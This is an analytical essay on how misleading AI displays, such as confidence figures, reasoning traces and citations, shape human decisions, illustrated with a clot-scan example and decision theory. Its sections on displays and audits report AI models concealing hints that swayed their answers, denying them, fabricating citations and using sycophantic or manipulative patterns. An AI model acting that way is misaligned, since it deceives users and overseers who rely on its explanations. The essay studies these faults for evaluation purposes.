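# Misleading AI evidence and human decisions: what interface audits show and what human studies must show

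## What it means for a misleading display to change a decision

AI systems often accompany an output with a display, which is anything shown to a person as evidence for that output. It may be an explanation, a trace of the reasoning that came before the output, citations, a summary of source documents, or a confidence score. A display is misleading if it misstates or omits what the sources, the data or the model's own workings support, whether or not anyone intended it. A faithful display is the corrected version of a misleading one. Much of the research on misleading displays is interface evidence, meaning findings about the display itself, and does not measure what people do after seeing one.

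Suppose an emergency doctor has a patient who may have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. An AI assistant puts the chance of a clot at 40%, but the records and test results available to it support 15%. The doctor must decide whether to order a CT scan of the lung arteries, which can show the clot but exposes the patient to radiation. *Finding an alternative diagnosis does not justify increased use of CT-pulmonary angiography* (2013) reports on 850 patients scanned in 2000, 2005 and 2008. The scans found clots in 9.3% of patients whose estimated probability beforehand was low, 20.9% of those for whom it was intermediate and 29.6% of those for whom it was high. The 15% figure falls between the rates for the low and intermediate groups, while 40% is well above the rate for even the high group.

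### How a display can mislead

The assistant's display could go wrong in several ways. Its summary of the record might falsely state that the patient had an earlier clot. It might omit a negative result on the D-dimer, a blood test that helps doctors rule clots out. It might cite a real study that reports no figure close to 40%. It might describe the patient accurately but give an inflated probability of a clot. Or it might attribute the estimate to the patient's fast pulse when the model based it on some other feature of the input.

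False statements and omissions are easiest to define where a reference text exists. For hospital discharge instructions, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) defines an omission as clinically important information that is in the reference and necessary for safe care but missing from the generated text. A hallucination is clinical information that the reference neither contains nor entails. Measured rates vary widely. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes a study of generated clinical notes in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 clinician-annotated sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. For a standalone model recommending emergency treatment for stroke, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026)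 reports a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% and a mean omission rate of 38.5%. Writing a note and recommending a treatment are different tasks, so neither pair of rates predicts how a clot assistant would perform. In both cases, omissions were more common than hallucinations, and a doctor is probably less likely to notice them because they leave nothing false on the screen.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than half of the generated citations it examined in neurocritical care contained an inaccuracy, and that 27% of GPT's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated. A doctor can detect an invented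 trial by searching a database for it, but finding out that a real paper does not support the claim takes longer because someone has to read it.

A confidence figure misleads when it is badly calibrated. A system is calibrated if a share p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct, or P(correct | confidence = p) = p. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave 500 medical exam questions to five models, the newest of which was GPT-5. In one condition, they replaced the correct option with one saying that the information was insufficient. Some models kept choosing a wrong answer with high confidence. With the original options, GPT-5's stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy, so overconfidence is a fault of particular models, and each model has to be checked for it.

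Explanations raise a further difficulty because nobody can tell from the text alone what produced the answer, so researchers change the input to find out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes experiments in which hints in the input changed models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning. In other experiments, the output denied that there was a hint, although the hint had demonstrably affected it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply the method to behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. The model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from max and min to a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30, which showed that the names had caused it. An explanation of the original answer that covered the arithmetic but not the names would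 have been unfaithful, even if it looked sensible.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithful traces, which reflect what the model relied on, from valid ones, whose steps are correct and fit with one another and with the conclusion. If the model reached its 15% figure in some other way, a valid argument for that figure would still help the doctor with this patient, but it would be misleading if the doctor used it to judge when to trust the assistant.

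The number of such faults is a poor measure of how serious they are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol count equally in a hallucination rate, although they would lead a clinician to do different things.

### Wrong advice and misleading evidence

Suppose the assistant also recommends the scan. That may still be good advice at a true risk of 15%, depending on the doctor's decision threshold. This is the probability above which the doctor should act, given how bad each possible mistake would be. If the risk is above the threshold, the assistant has supported a correct recommendation with misleading evidence. An assistant can also report the true risk of 15%, summarise the record accurately and still advise sending home a patient who ought to have the scan.

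Right answers with faulty support are easiest to measure in mathematics, where a program can check every step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on synthetic school-maths problems with known quantities and dependencies, using only valid reasoning traces. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid one. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, so a reader who redid the sums would have found no error. The problem looks much rarer in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), where 24 of 237 traces reached the right answer with an error somewhere in the reasoning, and the argument for the answer itself failed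 in only 2 of those 24. The frequency seems to depend on the model and the task, but either result shows that checking an assistant's recommendations does not check its evidence.

Experiments on people can fail to isolate the effect of a misleading explanation on a decision. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 participants AI answers to exam-style questions. Some answers were correct and came with a valid explanation; others were wrong and came with a persuasive one. Where participants said that the explanation was the basis of their trust, they rated that trust at 4.59 out of 7 for the correct answers and 4.53 for the wrong ones. Because the answer and the explanation changed at the same time, this comparison cannot isolate what the explanation did. It also measures self-reported trust, not decisions.

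### From display to outcome

Several steps lie between the 40% on the screen and any harm to the patient, and a study can measure people at any of them.

| Step | In the clot case | Claim that a measured effect at this step licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The screen shows 40% where the evidence supports 15% | The display is misleading |
| Seeing | The doctor reads the figure | People notice the display |
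| Belief | The doctor now thinks a clot fairly likely | The display changes what people think |
| Intention | The doctor says she would order a scan | The display changes what people say they will do |
| Decision | The doctor orders the scan | The display changes what people choose |
| Outcome | The patient has a needless scan, or the scan finds a clot | The display changes what happens to people |

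Evidence for a claim in one row does not establish the claims in the rows below. For example, doctors sometimes see evidence and decide against it. *Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans* (2021) reports that emergency doctors at three sites ordered 343 of 2,811 scans despite a negative D-dimer. Some may have had good reasons in the patient's history, but the test result did not settle the decision in these cases.

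Research on political persuasion has measured both belief and action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to people about real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Yet the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few versions, but in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing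 attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures.

Belief and action can also change together. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with professional fundraising canvassers and found that AI's advantage in changing attitudes extended to real-money donations. A researcher who measures only what the doctor with the 40% figure believes therefore cannot tell whether the doctor's actions changed too.

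### The decision effect

Let D stand for a doctor's choice, with D = 1 for ordering the scan and D = 0 for not ordering it. Each doctor has two possible choices for this patient: D(misleading), the choice after seeing 40%, and D(faithful), the choice after seeing 15%. The decision effect for that doctor is the difference between them. Over a group of doctors,

average effect = E[D(misleading)] − E[D(faithful)],

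where E means the average over the group. To take invented numbers, if 70 doctors in 100 would scan after seeing 40% and 50 in 100 after seeing 15%, the average effect is 0.70 − 0.50, or 20 percentage points. The average conceals its make-up. Perhaps the misleading figure moved 20 doctors towards scanning and none away from it, or perhaps it moved 30 one way and 10 the other.

Nobody can observe both choices for the same doctor on the same occasion. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference", and Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) use his phrase in *Challenges in Statistics*, their survey of the field. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem with Gemma because they could run the model thirty times on each version of a prompt. Each run started afresh, which a doctor who has already read 40% cannot do.

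Showing the same doctor 40% and then 15% does not solve the problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a headache that goes away after an aspirin. The person before the pill and the person after it count as two separate units, and the headache might have gone away anyway. *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA* (2016) reports that after a hospital required its doctors to write down a clinical score for the likelihood of a clot before ordering a scan, the share of scans that found a clot was 29.6%, up from 23.0% in an earlier group of patients. The new requirement may well have caused the rise, but a change in the mix of patients between the two periods could also have produced it, and we can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

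Comparing different doctors has a similar problem, called confounding. If hospitals with sicker patients happened to buy the assistant that overstates risk, their doctors would order more scans even if none of them looked at the figure. The textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that makes them worse by about half a point on average. When a perfect doctor treats only the patients the treatment will help, the treated patients score 2.17 points better than the untreated, so the treatment looks excellent. When a doctor flips a coin for each patient instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

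The coin works because it is unrelated to how ill the patient is, how cautious the doctor is or what the hospital usually does. If it decides who sees 40% and who sees 15%, the two groups of doctors will be alike on average in these respects and in any that nobody thought to record. The scanning rate among doctors who saw 15% then estimates what the other group's rate would have been if they had seen 15% too. Chance leaves some imbalance in any single experiment, but it tends to shrink as the number of doctors grows, and statistical tests allow for it.

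Random assignment still requires some assumptions. One doctor's display must not affect another doctor's choice, which is doubtful if colleagues discuss their cases. The misleading display and the display it is compared with must also each be clearly defined, because comparing 40% with no figure at all measures a different effect from comparing it with another figure. Researchers can assign whole departments where assigning individuals is impractical. *Diagnostic Strategy for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in Emergency Departments* (2022) sets out such a trial, with ten departments advised to use a new clot-probability score and ten continuing their current practice. The results of even a sound experiment apply first to the people in it, and Cinelli and colleagues list extrapolation to a quite different population among the common failures of causal research.

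### Changed decisions and worse decisions

A decision effect of 20 points means that doctors chose differently, not necessarily that they chose worse. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a computer-generated risk assessment at bail hearings. The judges' decisions matched the assessment's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they received it and 69.9% when they did not. Receiving it did not change how often they misclassified arrestees, for instance by demanding cash bail from someone who would not have reoffended.

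To say that a decision got worse, a researcher needs a scale. Decision loss is how much worse the outcome is, on a stated scale, because of a decision effect. If u(D, S) is the value of choice D when the patient's true condition is S, then

decision loss = E[u(D(faithful), S)] − E[u(D(misleading), S)].

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) define the value of an explanation in much the same way, as the average difference in payoff between people who receive it and people who do not. They note that this value can be negative. Their medical example is about a biopsy, but it also applies to the scan. A test that finds disease scores 1, a test that finds nothing scores 0, and not testing scores a fixed amount in between.

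At a true risk of 15%, a scan is worth 0.15 on average. If not scanning is worth 0.30, each extra scan loses 0.15, so 20 extra scans per 100 patients produce a decision loss of 0.03 per patient. If not scanning is worth only 0.05, each extra scan gains 0.10, and the decision loss is −0.02. In that case the misleading figure leaves patients slightly better off, because it leads doctors to order scans they should have ordered anyway. The decision effect is 20 points in both cases. Outcomes are also hard to score in practice, because the decision determines which ones anyone sees. If a patient is never scanned, for example, a clot may go unrecorded.

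Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge a choice by the information the person had. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain is likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. They trace poor decisions to four sources: starting from the wrong background probability, misreading what is on the screen, updating beliefs incorrectly, and picking the wrong action for the beliefs one holds. A doctor who reads a 40% chance of a clot, has no reason to doubt it and orders the scan may have made none of these mistakes, because the error was in the displayed figure. Scoring her choice against the 40% shows no loss, and scoring it against whether this patient had a clot mixes the effect of the display with luck. Researchers can measure the loss the display caused only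 by scoring her choice against the 15% that the evidence supported.

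## Audits, benchmarks and simulated users

Researchers don't need to involve a doctor to find out that a screen shows 40% where the evidence supports 15%. They collect a system's outputs, decide what each one should match, and score how far it departs from that. An audit does this for a product people already use. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so researchers can run the same test on many systems. The main difficulty is choosing what to compare each output with. Researchers can compare a citation with the page it cites and a summary with its source document, but a reasoning trace needs one comparison for validity and another for faithfulness.

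### Reasoning traces

Puduppully and colleagues tested validity by comparing each trace with its maths problem. A program checks, step by step, that every quantity in the model's trace is defined before it is used, that each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the required quantity. In one problem, the model must find how many organs a salt marsh contains, given facts about the manatees in each marsh and the organs in each manatee. Two quantities in this problem both equal 21, and a step that uses the wrong one fails the input check even though the result is the same.

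The models were trained on problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. An auditor who used only problems like those in training would have found very few such cases. The models were small and the problems artificial, so 31.6% is not an estimate for any commercial assistant. The check also doesn't show how a model reached its answer. A model trained on traces that belonged to other problems still answered 82% of questions in the training range correctly, mostly the shorter ones, but produced no valid traces.

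*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the faithfulness of traces from 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young assumed the hint was the cause and had another AI model judge whether the trace acknowledged relying on it. The judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

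These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, presumably because a trace can mention the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since almost any change of wording can alter a model's answer, and the method would count these switches as failures to disclose.

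Young also searched the traces and final answers separately. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A product that hides the trace would therefore give users a much less faithful account than one that shows the same model's trace.

A trace can affect the answer, however, even if it omits other things that affected it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment on three models whose responses contained a certain expected element more than 99% of the time. After the researchers inserted a hint into the trace, the element appeared in fewer than 15% of responses from the Qwen models and in 26% or 44% of those from DeepSeek-R1, depending on the hint.

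### Citations

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 models that search the web and write reports with references. A program splits each report into sentences, pairs each sentence with its citation, and fetches the cited page to see whether the link works. A language model then judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supports the facts stated. For the 11 leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who checks only that a link opens a page on the right topic will therefore usually find nothing wrong, and can miss facts that the page doesn't support.

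When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%.

Some failures are less serious than they sound. A citation fails the factual check if the page contradicts the sentence or doesn't address the point, or if the judge is unsure. The program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. The scores measure how well the citations support the text, so an unsupported sentence may still be true.

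Test questions may differ from what people ask in ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with controlled tests. They split each response into single claims and looked for support, first in the citation right after the claim, then in the response's other citations, and finally in pages that the search had returned but the response had not cited. The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims, and at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of these places. Only 1% to 2% of cited links were invented. Many claims rested on pages that the response never cited, so a user who follows the nearest link may find no support even though the assistant had retrieved some.

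Results vary widely between benchmarks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and different rules for what a source must contain, so a score means little without its scoring rule.

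In medicine, the SourceCheckup evaluation tested whether cited sources supported the statements in chatbots' answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that, in this evaluation, valid links did not guarantee full support, even for models that look up documents before answering. An audit that checks only whether sources exist can look much more reassuring. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that a clinical AI tool gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's clinical claims.

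### Answers about the news

Human experts can judge answers when no single source settles what is correct. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue, a third had serious sourcing problems and a fifth had major inaccuracies. According to a press release from EBU (2025), 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues, more than double the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

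Journalists are well placed to spot a distorted news story, but their employers have a stake in the result. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports similar findings from a Polish replication and notes that publishers now have to compete with AI. Readers might also consider some of the issues trivial, such as a missing attribution, which matters to a broadcaster whether or not it would mislead anyone.

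In a 2026 audit, the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and graded the answers with its own AI model. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is true, a reader who judges answers by their appearance would do worse than one who ignores it, though the audit did not test readers.

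For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right, but some gave different answers to the same question on different days. Gemini once answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. Anyone who checked only the arithmetic would have missed this error, and an audit that asked the question on a single day could easily have missed it too.

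### Overstated summaries and manipulative patterns

To check a summary for overstatement, a reviewer compares the strength of each claim with that of the matching passage in the source. The summary may describe a larger effect, express more certainty, or extend a finding to patients the original study did not include. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a manual review of AI-drafted updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The reviewers counted 62 errors of all kinds in GPT's drafts and 36 in Gemini's. Both models often called modest benefits "practice-changing", and Gemini tended to present early trial results as standard care. GPT used the wrong study data in 15 places and cited 12 studies that do not exist.

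Overstatements are harder to count than wrong numbers. Gemini reported 20 of 23 explicit trial results correctly but still exaggerated what the evidence meant, so a program that compared only the figures would have scored it fairly well. Deciding whether a benefit is modest takes clinical judgement, and two oncologists may well disagree.

Another type of benchmark tests for attempts to influence the user. DarkBench covers manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and tactics to keep users talking. It is a single-turn test in which a grader examines the model's one reply to a prompt, so the result is a count of patterns in text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study with 10,101 participants, found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether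 people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

### What a fault rate leaves open

All these methods are good at establishing that a fault exists, how often it occurs under the test conditions, and which systems have it. They can also compare successive versions of a product across thousands of outputs, at a lower cost than any study of human decisions could. The rates apply only to the versions tested and to questions like those in the test. Where an AI model does the grading, the rates also depend on how often that model is wrong. Amani and colleagues checked a sample of their automatic judgements against human ones and found 93% agreement. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their factual check by reviewing 50 to 100 judgements by hand.

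A fault rate can also set an upper limit on harm. If 30% of the displays that people see are misleading, and a misleading display affects only the person reading it, these displays cannot change more than 30% of decisions. The actual share could be far smaller, and an audit that supplies the 30% does not supply the other numbers needed to estimate it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who get a misleading display read the faulty part, half of those do not already know better, and a fifth of those would choose differently with a faithful display. The share of changed decisions is then 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.5%.

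Full Fact's questions vary in how likely people are to believe a wrong answer and how much it could affect their decisions. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Few British readers would have believed it. Full Fact also asked when England last won a major football trophy, and hardly anyone would base a decision on the answer. But another question was whether people need identification to vote, and a wrong answer could keep someone from voting.

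Users might also catch a fault by opening the source. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported and does not show whether users click when the answer matters most to them. Amani and colleagues used real conversations, but they list users' trust and behaviour among the things they did not study.

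A system's results when tested alone can differ greatly from its results when people use it. ScienceAlert describes a study in which chatbots working alone got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time. People using the same chatbots got it less than 35% of the time, no better than people without one. A misleading display could instead look worse when tested alone than in use, if most users ignored it or saw through it.

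### How often researchers test explanations on people

Human evaluation appears to be rare in research on explainable AI, which develops ways of making a model's outputs understandable. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of academic papers and found 18,254 on the subject. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Of these, 16 were off topic, 109 contained no human evaluation and 128 (0.7% of the original 18,254) did.

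The search could easily have missed relevant papers. It required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word from a short list that included "experiment", "test", "feedback" and "interview". The list did not include "study", and "participants" was not a search term. A paper whose abstract mentioned a user study with 40 participants would have failed the filter unless it also contained one of the required phrases. The researchers did not read the 18,001 papers that the filter removed, so 0.7% is the lowest the share could be, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher.

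Suh and colleagues allow for this, noting that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. But they also cite two smaller surveys that found higher shares. In one, a fifth of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested with users, and in the other, 8 of 25 papers on reinforcement learning did. These surveys covered narrower sets of papers but did not rely on a phrase in the abstract. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%, which is closer to the smaller surveys' results than to their own.

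The findings about the papers the researchers did read are firmer. Even among on-topic papers that used the language of human testing, 46% had not tested their method on anyone. Some of the 128 that had tested it only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, so a paper could count as validated in this survey without measuring any decisions. Thirteen of the 128 did not report how many people took part.

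### Language models as participants

Recruiting a few hundred emergency doctors is slow and expensive. A researcher could instead prompt a language model to act as an emergency doctor, show it either 40% or 15%, and record whether it orders the scan. She could do thousands of runs in an afternoon, and could even see what the same simulated doctor chooses with each figure. Some benchmarks already use models to play the other side of a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues mention OpenDeception, which looks for deception in simulated conversations between agents, and warn that the realism of the simulated users limits such tests.

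The researcher would measure the display's effect on the model, which equals its effect on doctors plus an error. More runs reduce only the part of the error that is due to chance. If the model is systematically easier or harder to mislead than doctors, ten thousand runs will give a very precise but wrong estimate of the effect on doctors.

Simulated doctors can also match real ones on average but miss how a display changes their decisions. In the earlier invented example, 70 doctors in 100 order a scan after seeing 40% and 50 in 100 after seeing 15%. If 60 in 100 simulated doctors order one in both cases, the overall scanning rate is exactly right, but the simulation shows no effect on decisions when the true effect is 20 points. To validate the method, researchers would have to compare real and simulated differences for many pairs of displays.

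There is reason to expect the differences to be wrong, because models vary greatly in how they respond to misleading cues and how readily they look things up. In Young's experiment, hints moved Qwen3.5-27B to the wrong option in 44.6% of cases on average, and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2%. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Neither experiment asked the models to play people, and instructions to do so might narrow the gaps. If the gaps remained, the share of simulated users who fell for a false figure, or who checked its source, would depend largely on the researcher's choice of model.

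A model that can find the right medical answer 95% of the time is an odd stand-in for a patient who cannot, because it may detect an error that a layperson would accept. Instructing the model to act like a layperson does not remove that ability. A simulation would also have to reproduce the differences between real people. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the United States, Britain and India.

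Simulated users are more useful for finding faults than for measuring the effects of those faults. They can hold long, varied conversations with an assistant, which bring out errors that a fixed list of questions would miss. They can also help a researcher with fifty possible displays choose the few worth testing on doctors. If the scanning rate in a simulation differs by 20 points between two displays, that result is a prediction about doctors, and researchers need to test it by showing doctors the same two displays.

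## Why a misleading display can leave decisions unchanged

Decision theory gives some idea of what to expect when doctors see two such displays, because it separates errors that could change a sensible person's choice from those that could not, including some very large ones.

### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues' definition of a decision problem includes a state, which is something about the world that is uncertain when the person chooses. In the clot case, the state is whether the patient has a clot. The person receives a signal, which is information correlated with the state, such as the figure on the screen. She then picks from a set of actions, here scanning or not scanning. A scoring rule S assigns a number to each combination of action and state.

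The definition also needs a joint probability distribution π(v, θ), which gives how often each signal v occurs together with each state θ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the person should attach to each state after seeing the signal:

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′),

where the sum runs over all the possible states. If the assistant shows 40% for 100 patients and 15 of them have clots, the probability of a clot given that signal is 15/100, or 15%, even though the screen shows 40%. The best action is the one with the highest average score, E[S(a, θ)], when the states have the probabilities in q. Nobody can work this out without knowing the scoring rule and something about the distribution, and Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies claiming to find flaws in people's decisions had told participants enough to do so.

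Their worked example is a traveller deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is late. Not booking scores −0.5 if the flight would have been on time and 0.8 if it would have been late. At a probability p of delay, booking scores 0.5 − 1.5p on average and not booking scores −0.5 + 1.3p. The two averages are equal when p is about 0.36, so the traveller should book if the chance of a delay is lower than that. Any problem with two states and two actions has a threshold like this one, unless one action is at least as good in both states.

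### Errors that cross the threshold

Suppose a needless scan has a loss of 1, a missed clot has a loss of 3, and a correct choice has no loss. If the probability of a clot is p, the average loss is 1 − p from scanning and 3p from not scanning. Scanning is the better choice when 1 − p is less than 3p, or when p is above 0.25. The table shows what happens when a doctor acts on various wrong estimates of p.

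| Probability the evidence supports | Probability displayed | Best choice on the evidence | Choice after believing the display | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | Scan | Scan | 0 |
| 15% | 40% | Don't scan | Scan | 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40 |
| 40% | 15% | Scan | Don't scan | 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60 |
| 24% | 26% | Don't scan | Scan | 0.76 − 0.72 = 0.04 |

The largest error in the table, inflating 40% to 80%, causes no loss because the doctor should scan at either figure. When an error does change the choice, the loss is 4 × |p − 0.25|, where p is the probability the evidence supports. A small error can change the choice when the patient's risk is close to the threshold, but those changes also cause the smallest losses.

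Now suppose the assistant inflates the figure for every one of 100 patients, from 40% to 80% for 90 of them and from 15% to 40% for the other 10. An audit would find a fault rate of 100% and an average error of 38.5 percentage points. But the error moves the figure across the threshold for only 10 patients. If 60% of doctors follow the display in those cases, and the rest decide as they would have with the faithful figure, the scanning rate rises by 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 percentage points. The decision loss is 0.06 × 0.40, or 0.024 per patient. An assistant that inflated the figure for only those 10 patients would have a fault rate of 10% and the same effect on decisions.

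Doctors also differ in their thresholds. A doctor who thinks a missed clot is nine times as bad as a needless scan should scan when the risk is above 10%, so she scans whether the figure is 15% or 40%. Neither figure is high enough for a doctor who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, because he should scan only above 50%. The inflated figure can change the decision only for doctors who think a missed clot is between 1.5 and about 5.7 times as bad as a needless scan. Two sound experiments could therefore find very different effects from the same display if they recruited doctors who weigh these mistakes differently.

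Few doctors would adopt the displayed figure outright. If a doctor's own estimate is 15% and she moves 30% of the way towards a displayed 40%, she ends up at 22.5% and still doesn't scan. She has to move more than 40% of the way, past 25%, before her choice changes. A study of decisions would therefore miss the display's clear effect on her beliefs.

People may also prefer one adviser to another without acting differently. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, after talking to another participant, or without advice. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed donations. The researchers recruited about 150 people for each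 condition, so they could have missed a small effect. They also asked the advised participants to state a preference before the conversation, which may have made some reluctant to change it.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, calculate how much worse off someone is for trusting miscalibrated predictions. In their example, a forecast gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days, and it rains on 20% of those days. On the other days, the forecast is 60% and it rains on 80%. The average calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 50% or more would make the same choices with correct forecasts, so the error does them no harm. Someone with a threshold of 30% would carry an umbrella unnecessarily on all the 40% days, even though the true chance of rain is only 20%.

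To cover every such user, Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss, the largest average loss that trusting the forecasts could cause in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it is at most twice the average calibration error. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes that error as only a loose upper bound on the loss. So if an audit finds a small calibration error, people who trust the figures can't lose much on average, whatever they are deciding. A large error means that trusting the figures would cause significant losses in some decisions, but those may not be the decisions the system's users face.

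Users may also learn to correct the figures. Hu and Wu point out that someone who sees enough forecasts and outcomes will work out that 40% means 20%. A doctor has less chance to learn this, since clots in patients she doesn't scan may go unrecorded. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a person who knows how large the errors might be but not which figures are wrong. The threshold they derive to limit this person's worst-case regret differs from the best threshold for accurate figures. A doctor who distrusts the assistant may therefore have good reason to depart from its figure even when the figure is right.

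### Choices that change without a false statement

Conversely, a display that passes every accuracy check can change what people choose. Suppose one summary of the patient's record opens with a fast pulse and recent surgery and mentions the negative D-dimer in its last line, while another has the same sentences in the opposite order. An ideal reader would get the same information from both, but a hurried doctor might put the risk at 30% after reading one and 15% after reading the other, which are on opposite sides of the 25% threshold.

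People can choose differently between logically equivalent options because of how the options are presented. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and *Framing Matters* (2026) summarises a long line of research on it. According to *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025), purely Bayesian models of communication leave this effect out.

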